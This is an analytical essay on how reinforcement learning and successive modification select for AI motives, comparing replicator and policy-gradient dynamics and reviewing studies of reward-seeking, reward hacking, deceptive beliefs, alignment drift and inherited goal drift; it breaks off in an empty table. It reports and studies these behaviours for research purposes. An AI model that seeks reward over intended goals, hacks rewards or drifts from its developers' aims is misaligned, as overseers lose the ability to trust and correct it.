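Suppose that a model engages in reward-seeking on a share p of its attempts at a task, and that these attempts earn g more reward on average than the others. Biologists describe selection with the *replicator equation*, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, apply to machine learning. A variant's share grows at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the difference between the variant's payoff and the average payoff. Reward-seeking attempts earn (1 − p)g more than the average, so

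growth rate of p = p(1 − p)g

It is easier to follow the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when p is one half and negative when it is smaller. They change at the growth rate of p divided by p(1 − p), so

growth rate of the log-odds = g

If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% of attempts, the log-odds are about −6.9. With a gap of 0.1, they reach zero after about 6.9/0.1 = 69 units of time. After another 69 units, reward-seeking makes up 99.9% of attempts. The numbers here and below are illustrative, not measurements of any AI system.

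This is a strong argument for expecting reward-seeking, since even a modest advantage eventually makes it go from very rare to nearly universal. But the argument depends on two assumptions. One is that p starts above zero, because under the equation a p of zero stays at zero. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so there was no desire for fitness that selection could favour. A language model, however, has been trained on a great deal of text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts. The contraception example is therefore weak evidence that such a model will not come to seek reward.

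The other critical assumption is that g is above zero. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If picking up trash by habit earns as much reward as picking it up for the reward, g is zero and the log-odds don't change. His position and the selection argument are then compatible but differ on the values of p and g.

### Where training is selection

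The replicator equation exactly describes one kind of training. Suppose a policy is a mixture of fixed behaviours, each with one adjustable number, its *logit*. The policy sets each behaviour's probability in proportion to e raised to the power of its logit, which is called a softmax. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that training follows the replicator equation if it uses *natural* gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move.

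The ordinary policy gradient measures a step by how far the logits move. Each logit then changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability multiplied by its advantage over the average. With two behaviours, the better one's logit rises at the rate p(1 − p)g and the other's falls at the same rate. The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so

growth rate of the log-odds = 2p(1 − p)g

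When p is 0.1%, this is about 500 times slower than under the replicator equation. The table shows how long the better behaviour takes to reach half of all attempts when g is 0.1.

| Starting share | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 1% | 46 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 5,060 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 50,100 |

A higher learning rate would shorten every time in a column by the same factor, so the pattern down the column would not change. Making a rare behaviour ten times rarer adds 23 units to the wait under the replicator equation, but makes the wait about ten times as long under the policy gradient.

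The delay arises because only attempts that include a behaviour provide information about it during training. To reproduce the replicator equation from sampled attempts, an algorithm must divide each update by the probability of the sampled behaviour. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in the ordinary policy gradient but remains in the replicator version, which makes its updates noisier. A behaviour with 0.1% probability would get no direct update on most attempts, then an update a thousand times the usual size when it was sampled. Hennes and colleagues proposed the replicator version for settings such as games, where an action can become useful after the policy has almost stopped taking it.

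In both versions, the better behaviour eventually takes over if its advantage lasts, so "training is selection" is right about the direction of change, though it can be badly wrong about how long the change takes. Neither equation is exact for a language model, because the same weights affect many behaviours at once.

### When the behaviour rarely appears

Both equations also leave out chance. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of attempts, about 60% of batches of 512 attempts will not contain it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small language models they trained from scratch on text puzzles.

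In one puzzle, a key opens a chest four times out of five. In a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the models saw the switch from key to hammer in their original training games. They then applied a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same puzzle several times and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group.

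When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions in the original games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced its already low initial probability by between a quarter and a half. Under either equation, a behaviour with a positive advantage can only become more common.

Whether a run learned the switch depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt makes the switch and wins, which the researchers could calculate before training. The chance of learning it was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. When the researchers ran four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. Limiting the amount of training can therefore keep a rare behaviour out, but the limit must be lower for behaviours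 that are less rare.

Most runs also learned to switch tools on either all nine types of puzzle or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of puzzle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule for what to do when the usual tool fails. The replicator equation leaves out this kind of generalisation, because each behaviour in it becomes more or less common based only on how that behaviour was rewarded.

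### When the advantage shrinks

So far the gap has stayed at 0.1. But a model also gets better at the task itself during training, and once it solves nearly every problem without thinking about the grader, reward-seeking has little to add. Suppose that the gap shrinks exponentially at a rate k, so that after a time t it is 0.1 × exp(−kt). Under the replicator equation, the total gain in log-odds over an endless training run is

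total gain = 0.1/k

If k is 0.02, the gain is 5. The log-odds rise from −6.9 to −1.9, and reward-seeking levels off at about 13% of attempts. If k is 0.01, the gain is 10 and reward-seeking levels off at about 96%. Reward-seeking levels off at half of attempts if k is about 0.0145, meaning the gap halves every 48 units of time.

Two people can therefore agree that reward-seeking helps at first and still reach opposite conclusions about where it ends up. The outcome depends on whether the initial gap, divided by the rate at which it closes, exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

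With the ordinary policy gradient, both of these values of k give the same answer. Even if k is 0.01, reward-seeking rises only from 0.1% to 0.102% before it loses its advantage. For reward-seeking to reach 50%, k would have to be about 0.0002. In this example, the choice between the two equations reverses the result, even though it looks like a logistical assumption, a simplification that should not matter.

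### Many tasks at once

A shrinking gap matters less if reward-seeking can spread from one task to another. *Physics of RL* (2026), a post that sets out a toy model of this process, classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. The expected reward on a task is then

p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

where each skill is the average reward for attempts of that kind. Local skill consists of habits that work on one task and may be useless on the next. Three sets of quantities determine the result.

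- The *skill gap* is reward-seeking skill minus local skill. It corresponds to g above.
- *Learnability* is how quickly a skill improves with practice. A skill also improves faster when more of the attempts use it, so a rare way of reasoning gets little practice.
- *Transfer* is how much a change on one task carries over to another. The frequency of reward-seeking, reward-seeking skill and local skill can each transfer to a different extent.

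On a single task, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage that local skill closes too slowly, as when k is 0.01, or by starting with no advantage but improving quickly enough to overtake local skill. The post mostly assumes that reward-seeking is rare at first, since its emergence would otherwise need little explanation.

The equations keep the same form with many identical tasks, but transfer raises the effective learnabilities. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly does, each added task reinforces reward-seeking further but does little to close the gap. The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking dominates after training. It is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

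We can extend the example with k = 0.02 to show this. Suppose a tenth of each task's push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other task, and local skill does not transfer. With N tasks, the log-odds on each task grow 1 + (N − 1)/10 times as fast as with one. Under the replicator equation, reward-seeking reaches half with 5 tasks if it starts at 0.1% and with 10 if it starts at 0.01%. Under the ordinary policy gradient, it needs about 1,000 and 10,000 tasks respectively. Only the policy-gradient numbers give a straight line on logarithmic axes, because under the replicator equation the number of tasks needed depends on the logarithm of the starting share.

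Local skill may transfer too. If it transfers as well as reward-seeking does in this example, the gap closes faster by the same factor, and the number of tasks makes no difference. So the claim that diverse training favours reward-seeking depends on which of the two transfers better.

The post also reports simulations in which the tasks differ. The author placed up to 10,000 tasks at random points in an abstract space, let transfer weaken with distance, and varied the starting conditions from task to task. Reward-seeking again increased with diversity, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. This condition is weaker than the one for identical tasks, perhaps because reward-seeking can take hold on a few favourable tasks and spread to others. The critical numbers mean little, since the author rescaled the distances between tasks to make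 the different arrangements comparable. An AI coding model wrote the simulation code.

### Assumptions and objections

The author warns against taking the details too seriously and calls several of the assumptions unrealistic:

- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, with nothing in between.
- A single number represents the tendency towards reward-seeking on each task.
- Getting better at the task without reward-seeking does not help reward-seeking attempts, or the reverse.
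- The effects of transfer from different tasks simply add up.

The third assumption, that local skill does not raise the reward of reward-seeking attempts, is probably false, because an AI that has learned to program can use that ability whatever it is thinking about. The author suggests a version without this assumption and expects reward-seeking to win more easily in it. The formal model also assumes that the AI trains on all tasks in parallel, though the author found similar results when the tasks came in order of difficulty.

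One commenter wanted the model to account for how much learning and reasoning each strategy takes. If reward-seeking relies on local skill and adds only extra reasoning about the grader, a system might do better to improve its local skill instead. But one general strategy could be easier to learn than a thousand local ones. In the equations above, a penalty for long reasoning would reduce g and could make it negative, in which case training would remove reward-seeking. The author limits the claim that reward-seeking always has an advantage to cases where such penalties are ignored and the system is intelligent enough to work out what the reward function favours.

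The same commenter had considered defining reward-seeking as whatever transfers across tasks, but rejected this because arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with reward. This points to a larger gap in the argument, which is that the model gives reward-seeking only one rival, local skill, and assumes that it transfers poorly. Careful reading of instructions and a real interest in what the user wants might transfer just as well as reward-seeking. Diverse training would then favour all three over narrow habits, and the model would not show which of the three wins.

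Others questioned what the result would mean for safety. One noted that an AI with a mistaken goal could deceive people to achieve it without ever thinking about reward. The author agrees that the model does not separate good outcomes from bad ones, and that a reward-seeker might behave well outside training if it considered what a good grader would want.

### When two motives earn the same reward

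The research group Geodesic studied a case where two behaviours earn equal rewards and a third earns less. Under the replicator equation, the two best behaviours keep their original ratio as they replace the third. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the more common of the two is sampled more often, which makes it more common still. Barzdukas and colleagues had already proved that its ratio to the other keeps growing.

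This effect can be large. Suppose a model starts by solving a task 6% of the time to help the user and 4% of the time to score well, and fails the other 90% of the time. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the policy gradient gives about 91% for helping and 8% for scoring well, while the replicator equation gives 59% and 40%. If the two starting shares were swapped, scoring well would end up at about 91% under the policy gradient.

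Geodesic also simulated training on finite samples. Starting from equal shares, some runs moved towards one of the equally good behaviours and some towards the other, depending on what the model happened to try early. The results varied more when each step used fewer samples and a higher learning rate. Developers who train a model once see only one of these possible outcomes.

In another example, honest attempts solve 80% of tasks while a hack always earns the reward. When the model was equally likely to try either at first, training moved it towards the hack. When the hack was initially rare enough, the model learned the honest solution first, but longer training still shifted it to the hack. A good starting point can therefore determine which motive the model ends up with when both earn exactly the same reward, but it only delays the shift to the worse motive when that motive earns more.

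Geodesic then modelled motives separately from actions, using an aligned and a misaligned motive that produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two behaved identically throughout training, but only those that started with more of the aligned motive than the misaligned one behaved well afterwards. Geodesic describes these models as aids to intuition, not proof that language models behave this way. They cover one task and at most three options, and the exact dynamics depend on the softmax.

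Barzdukas and colleagues tested a related idea on Gemma 3 1B, a language model with a billion weights. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were otherwise the same. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

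The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although training never penalised correct answers to B. Training had selected a whole pattern of behaviour, including the part it never tested. The result held for three other language models. But the researchers had built the two characters into the model, so the experiment shows what selection does once such patterns exist, not whether ordinary pre-training creates them or how common each would be.

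### What has to be measured

Under ordinary assumptions, reinforcement learning can produce either a reward-seeker or a collection of useful habits. Reward-seeking tends to take over if it is common enough at the start to appear in successful attempts, if its advantage lasts, and if it transfers better than its rivals. When it has no advantage, the starting mixture and chance events early in training matter most. Anyone confident of either outcome needs evidence about these quantities from real training runs. Some people try to estimate the starting mixture by counting the possible goals that fit the training data, but that argument also needs testing.

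*Physics of RL* argues that analysing developers' existing training runs would be hopeless, because nobody could isolate one assumption at a time. It proposes experiments on simpler systems instead. Researchers would choose or create tasks on which reward-seeking gives a known advantage, and fine-tune a model to seek reward at a known starting rate. After training it on each task separately, they would check whether the rate of reward-seeking follows an S-shaped curve, whether a larger advantage speeds up its growth, and how far it spreads to tasks the model never trained on. Training on many tasks together would show whether reward-seeking can take hold from a lower starting rate.

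Parts of this are already practical. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model to produce a chosen quotation 20% of the time before reinforcement learning begins, which sets the starting rate of a much simpler behaviour. Setting the starting rate of a way of reasoning is harder because a classifier has to recognise that reasoning in text that can be ambiguous.

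OpenAI's o3, a large model, provides some evidence about p. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies reasoning about how training or evaluation works, which it calls metagaming. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the post's finding that this reasoning became more frequent during part of o3's training, before any safety training. That contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning never strengthens thoughts about reward.

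The rising share is weaker evidence that o3 was becoming a reward-seeker. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* gives a sceptical reading of the published transcripts. The researchers reply in the discussion there that they do not consider metagaming harmful in itself, and that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training. A real advantage, transfer from a few tasks or the amplification of an early lead could also each produce a rising share, and these causes lead to different predictions about what further training would do.

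Written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what drives a model's behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try a more direct method, using synthetic documents to give a model contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If the model acts on such beliefs, changing them should change its behaviour, whatever its written reasoning contains. A commenter on the forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, asks whether this works only because no developer has yet used such a measure in training. If developers rewarded low scores on it, training would favour models that seek less reward, but it would equally favour reward-seekers that the test fails to detect.

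## Simulating a population: drift away from intended values

Developers keep modifying a model after its first round of training, then build successors from it. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask whether a system can stay *aligned* through these changes, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. Their *alignment drift hypothesis* is that a system that starts out aligned will become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select against misalignment using imperfect measures that stay the same.

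One argument that systems will drift from intended values uses an analogy with entropy. The molecules of a gas have far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, so random motion leads to disorder. Similarly, if far more possible systems are misaligned than aligned, random modifications should lead to misalignment. Whether misaligned systems do far outnumber aligned ones is disputed.

They also object that their own argument is suspiciously general, since it seems to apply to any property that few possible systems have. Hardly any settings of a network's weights produce working programs, yet years of modification have made language models better at programming, because developers measure that ability and keep the changes that improve it. So the comparison with entropy can't settle the matter without some account of how often modifications cause harm and how much of it developers catch.

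### Why the drift slows down

Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents that differed in how likely they were to drift. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped about as much between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 10 and 100. How fast it fell depended on how the drift rates were distributed at the start.

A bare version with three rules, simple enough to solve by hand, shows where the slowdown comes from.

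1. Every agent starts out aligned and has its own fixed probability p of drifting.
2. At each step, each aligned agent drifts with its probability p.
3. An agent that has drifted never returns.

An agent is still aligned after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t. If p varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, the average of this probability is

share still aligned = 1/(t + 1)

The next step reduces the share to 1/(t + 2), so the fraction of the remaining agents that drift at that step is

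drift rate among the remaining agents = 1 − (t + 1)/(t + 2) = 1/(t + 2)

Among agents that are still aligned, the drift rate falls from 50% at the first step to about 1% at the hundredth. It falls because the unstable agents have left the aligned group, although no agent has become more stable. The same formula applies to a single system whose drift rate is unknown. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at first, and the system has gone through t modifications without drifting, the chance that the next one causes drift is 1/(t + 2).

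If no agent has a drift rate below 5%, the rate among the remaining agents falls towards 5%, and the aligned share soon shrinks exponentially. The table compares four starting populations.

| Drift rates at the start | Aligned after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every agent | 0.1% | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Even between 5% and 100% | 5.4% | 0.006% | almost none | almost none |
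| Even between 0 and 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Even on a logarithmic scale, from one in a million to 100% | 79% | 62% | 46% | 29% |

Only the last row falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. In that population, as many agents have drift rates between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. By step t, most agents with rates well above 1/t have drifted, and most with rates well below it have not. Each tenfold increase in t therefore adds another group of the same size to those that have drifted.

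The long-run result therefore depends on the most stable agents. If a fifth of all agents had a drift rate of exactly zero, the aligned share would never fall below 20%. The hypothesis rules this out by assuming that every system drifts eventually, and the simulation can't test that assumption.

### What a fixed test changes

The basic model leaves out developers' attempts to select against misalignment. Suppose that each modification has a 1% chance of making a system misaligned, that a test misses 10% of these cases, and that developers undo the modifications it catches. The chance of undetected drift is then 0.1% per modification, and a system has a 37% chance of still being aligned after 1,000 modifications. Without the test, its chance would be about 0.004%. The test greatly delays drift, but the probability that the system is still aligned approaches zero as modifications accumulate.

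With a fixed miss rate, drift is certain eventually, but it may not be if developers keep improving the test. If the miss rate halves every 100 modifications, the expected number of missed failures is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. The system then keeps about an 82% chance of staying aligned, however long the process goes on. Slower improvement may not be enough. If the miss rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, the sum grows without limit and drift is still certain eventually.

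The calculation also assumes that later tests never catch a flaw that an earlier one missed, as would happen if the test had a blind spot. If each later test had an independent 90% chance of finding the flaw, and developers could go back to an older version, few flaws would last beyond two or three rounds. Two people who disagree about drift may therefore be imagining different kinds of test, one that errs at random and one that always overlooks the same thing.

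### Beliefs, test scores and offspring

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents the test explicitly. It treats an AI model as a collection of beliefs, each with two numbers. A belief's *value* is the good or harm it does in the world, and its *alignment signal* is how good it looks to an evaluator. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it has a negative value and a positive signal, though nothing in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

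An earlier web version, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, lists the settings. The population has 300 models, each with 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000. Each generation has four steps, and most runs last 100 generations.

1. The evaluator asks 75 or 100 questions, each of which activates a random tenth of the beliefs.
2. A model's score on a question is the average alignment signal of its activated beliefs, and its *fitness* is its average score over all the questions.
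3. The program draws parents at random and weights each model by e raised to the power of β times its fitness. The number β is the selection pressure. At β = 5, a lead of 0.2 in fitness makes a model about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent.
4. Each child copies its parent's beliefs. In runs with mutation, the program also swaps each belief for a random one with a probability of 1%.

In the simplest runs, values and signals follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ between them. As Eicher raised ρ from 0 to 1, the average true value at the end rose from about zero to 0.40, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero. Final fitness stayed between 0.39 and 0.43. Changing β between 1 and 15 made little difference to the final average true value, which stayed between 0.17 and 0.23.

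Much of this follows from the fitness rule, which includes the alignment signal but not the value. Without mutation, selection can only spread one of the 300 models that exist at the start. The average of 50 signals has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14, and the best of 300 such averages is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. That gives a fitness of 0.41, in the middle of Eicher's range. The expected value is ρ times the signal, so it should be about 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.41 at ρ = 1, which also matches. A hundred generations of evolution therefore do little more than pick the best of the 300 initial models according to a flawed proxy. Stronger selection speeds this up but hardly changes which model wins.

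### A rise that was mostly there at the start

Eicher next replaced the single distribution with three clusters of beliefs. Benign beliefs average 0.7 in both value and signal. Deceptive beliefs have the same average signal but an average value of −0.7, and neutral beliefs average 0.1 in value and 0.2 in signal. When the deceptive cluster had a proportion of 0.1, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population, an increase Eicher calls troubling.

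However, the 0.1 is the weight of one cluster, while the 32% is the share of all beliefs that have a negative value and a positive signal. Because the clusters overlap, these include about 8% of the benign beliefs and 31% of the neutral ones. The other two clusters have weights of 0.3 each. If the program rescales the weights to add up to one, about 30% of all beliefs meet the definition of deceptive before any selection, and the share then rises to 32%.

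At β = 15, mutation raised average fitness, the test score, from 0.70 to 0.96 because it kept supplying new beliefs for selection to act on. True value was slightly negative and fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. The signs again come from the settings, even though the population appears to get better at the test and worse in fact. These runs drew on four deceptive beliefs for every three benign and three neutral ones. Both true values lie between −0.04, the average for that pool, and −0.10, the average if selection removed every neutral belief. The benign and deceptive clusters have identical signals, so the evaluator can't distinguish them, and the sign depends on which kind is more numerous.

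The last set of runs is more informative, because Eicher compared several interventions with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation. New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs *lowered* true value by 0.060, a result the fitness rule does not guarantee. Eicher suggests the drop may be a temporary disruption. Gradually increasing the correlation between signal and value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered fitness. With both interventions and mutation, true value rose by 0.122, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, and fitness hardly changed.

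Eicher concludes that the interventions reinforce one another, but part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. In the web version's settings, the evaluator in the combined runs improved towards a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9, and both the improvements and the new questions came more often. Better evaluators raise true value almost by definition in this simulation, so the comparison can show synergy only if the evaluator improves equally in both conditions. Eicher also did not test the interventions in pairs, and lists this as future work.

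### Checks on a simulation

A simulation's results can look like discoveries when the programmer has in effect built them in. Solving a simple case by hand is the easiest safeguard. Eicher did this for the starting population, where the expected share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, or one in six at ρ = 0.5. This confirms that the program draws beliefs correctly. The best-of-300 calculation also predicts how selection will change those beliefs.

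A simulation also needs a baseline without the mechanism under study. In the drift model, variation between agents causes the slowdown. If every agent instead has the average rate of 50%, the aligned share after ten steps drops from 9.1% to 0.1%. In Eicher's case, the natural baseline is β = 0, where test scores have no effect on reproduction, but the listed settings start at β = 1.

A single run can mislead by chance. With 10,000 agents and drift rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 99 should still be aligned after 100 steps, give or take 10. After 10,000 steps the expected number is one, and about 37% of runs would end with none. Eicher ran each condition 50 times. The standard deviation between runs was typically about 0.125 with three clusters. At that level, the difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.025, so an effect below about 0.05 is hard to distinguish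 from chance. The better evaluator's effect on true value was 0.048, just short of significance after Eicher corrected for the number of comparisons. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs. Ecologists have software that estimates how many runs a model needs, such as the package in *Sensitivity analysis of Repast computational ecology models with R/Repast*.

The modeller should also vary the settings. *ASAS-NANP symposium*, a guide to livestock simulations, calls changing one factor at a time the most straightforward approach and mentions designs that vary several at once. Varying several at once catches effects that changing one at a time can miss. In Eicher's simulation, for example, strong selection produces much higher scores with mutation than without it, so a sweep over β in a population without mutation would understate how much selection can raise scores.

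Finally, other people need to be able to rebuild the model. According to *Modelling for policy*, written for researchers on tropical diseases, open-source software is only the first step in documentation. Simulations of individual agents also need a full account of what can happen to each agent and how likely it is. *An introduction to agent‐based models as an accessible surrogate to field‐based research* describes the standard format ecologists use for this, the Overview, Design concepts and Details protocol. Eicher published both code and settings, and without the settings nobody could have noticed that the "0.1" population starts out about 30% deceptive.

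### When alignment is costly

In the drift model and in Eicher's simulation, being aligned does not itself put an agent at a disadvantage. If it does, selection pushes the population away from alignment even without random drift. Chassang (2026) studies this case in *Interactive Alignment*, using a simulation in which a real AI model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, makes the decisions for 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops. Each farm follows a written constitution, which at first requires it to give at least half of its beer to humans.

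In each round, each farm chooses seeds and meets a random partner whose constitution it can read. If both agree to trade, they make beer, and each then decides how much to give to humans and how much to invest in growth. Forty farms die, and the survivors fill their places in proportion to how much they invested, passing on their constitutions. Each farm also has a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch, and every farm revises its constitution in light of recent results.

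Chassang ran three versions ten times each, for 100 rounds, with matching random seeds.

| Starting constitution | Trades completed | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 99% | 14% | 2,371 |
| Share, and refuse partners who do not | 92% | 22% | 3,412 |
| Share, and also refuse partners who are not selective in the same way | 76% | 27% | 3,472 |

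By the last 20 rounds, the share had fallen to about 6% in all three. Few constitutions became openly selfish, but notes about seeds and growth gradually displaced or weakened the commitment to humans.

The strictest constitution gave humans a larger share of a smaller output, so they got no more beer in total than under the second. It should also have been stable according to Chassang's first mathematical model, in which a very large population faces one small invasion. A second model has a finite population and repeated mutations. If strict farms share half their output in this model, selfish farms grow faster once they exceed a third of the population, and in the long run the population is almost always selfish.

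The second model explains the direction of the collapse better than its speed. By Chassang's formula, a single selfish farm among 100 strict ones has a 1.5 to the power −99 chance of taking over, or about four in a billion billion. If mutations were rare, the collapse would take vastly longer than 100 rounds. Its speed more likely comes from the high rates of replacement and rewriting, which Chassang chose to make the simulation cheaper. A fourth constitution, which shares and refuses partners only when farms like it form a large majority, kept the share higher for longer than the other three.

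*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with mathematics alone. Once humans no longer control the AI population, its least aligned type eventually dominates unless people keep offering benefits that favour aligned systems. The more AI generations per human generation, the faster the aligned types' share of the population shrinks.

### Evidence from trained models

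Experiments with real training loops are small so far, but they test such models directly. In the project *value dynamics*, the researcher trained two language models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to prefer risky gambles or to describe their own code as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those.

The project borrows its main equation from animal breeding:

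change in one round = spread × agreement

*Spread* is the standard deviation of the trait among the six answers, and *agreement* is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. With a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 above the average. The equation needs no extra factor because the best two of six draws from a normal distribution average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to one.

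Using only measurements from the first round, the project predicted the final value of the trait with an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 when assuming no change. A version with random noise put 89% of the real outcomes inside its 80% prediction bands, so the bands were slightly too wide. The largest source of error was that the judge's agreement changed during a run. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this change was enough to make the trait rise in some runs and fall in others. Drift in these loops was therefore measurable and partly predictable, but its direction depended on the judge, and the models had no default tendency to move towards the worse trait.

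A model in such a loop can also change without selection. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes further training of 108 misaligned models, each of which researchers had fine-tuned to show a particular fault. The seven training methods all rewarded a model for agreeing with its own output. They usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Africa and Mani proved that the effect of keeping the highest-scoring answer depends, as in best-of-n sampling, on whether higher scores go with better answers. But much of the reduction in faults such as reward hacking remained when they trained models on their own answers without selecting among them, so a formal model in which selection causes the whole change would be wrong.

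Systems can also drift without any change to their weights. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages urged them to put the environment first. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while the seven newer models and variants, all from 2025, hardly drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

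These results count against a high drift rate in a single recent model working alone. They also cast doubt on the bare drift model's simplifying assumption that each agent drifts independently. If agents can pick up drift from one another's work, the most stable agents don't protect the population the way the table suggests, because their own drift rates rise as more of the agents around them drift.

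## Testing the simplifications: mixed strategies and development races

*Robustness analysis* is the general method for checking a simplification like the drift model's assumption that agents are independent. A modeller changes the logistical assumptions, which are made only so that the model can be solved, and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed comparing several models that simplify in different ways, because every model of a living system gets something wrong. If the models agree, the result probably comes from what they have in common. In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg described the procedure in more detail. The modeller finds a result that several models share, identifies the structure that produces it, states the result as a conditional, and looks for conditions under which it fails. One of Weisberg's examples is the classic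 model of predators and prey, in which both populations rise and fall in endless cycles. If the modeller adds a limit on how many prey the land can feed, the cycles die out, but a poison that kills both species still raises the number of prey per predator.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models can also agree because they share a mistake. If every model in a set assumes that prey are spread evenly over the land, their agreement is weak evidence about a place where prey can hide. Agreement is therefore most useful when the models differ on the assumption a critic doubts. When changing an assumption reverses the conclusion, the result is often more informative than agreement, because it shows that the conclusion depends on that assumption. Two recent disputes about AI each include such a reversal.

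### One verdict for every copy

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a case in which selection among copies of an AI system does not favour the action that earns a reward most often.

In the model, all copies of an agent face the same situation in each generation, such as a request to share a document. A copy can take the *task action*, which completes the job by sending the document, or the *conduct action*, which follows a rule by withholding it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that took it reproduce. Every copy inherits the same policy, so a fixed share f of the population takes the task action.

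Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest, and each successful copy leaves two offspring. The population then multiplies by 2f in a generation that rewards the task action and by 2(1 − f) in one that rewards conduct. Ten typical generations include eight that reward the task action and two that reward conduct. Over those ten generations, the population grows by a factor of 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9, if f is 80%, and by 1.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 1.7, if f is 95%. If f is 100%, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens on average in the fifth generation.

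The growth rate per generation is the average logarithm of these factors:

growth rate = 0.8 ln(2f) + 0.2 ln(2(1 − f))

This peaks at 0.19 when the share is 80% and falls to 0.05 at 95%. Brennan and colleagues prove that the best share always equals the frequency with which the environment rewards the task. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion, under which they divide their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities.

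Under this policy, an individual copy succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, compared with 80% if it always took the task action. After ten generations, a population that matches the reward frequency has an expected size of 22 times its starting size, compared with 110 times for one that always takes the task action. But the average of 110 comes entirely from the 11% of runs in which the environment never rewards conduct and the population grows 1,024-fold, while in the other 89% the population goes extinct.

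### Separate verdicts

Now change one assumption and let the environment decide separately for each copy, still rewarding the task 80% of the time. In a large population luck averages out, so the population multiplies by the same factor in every generation:

2 × (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f))

The growth rate is largest when every copy takes the task action, at ln 1.6, or 0.47. The policy that led to certain extinction is now the best one. The table also shows an intermediate case from the paper's appendix, in which all copies share one verdict in half of the generations and receive separate verdicts in the other half.

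| Share taking the task action | Common verdict | Common half the time | Separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
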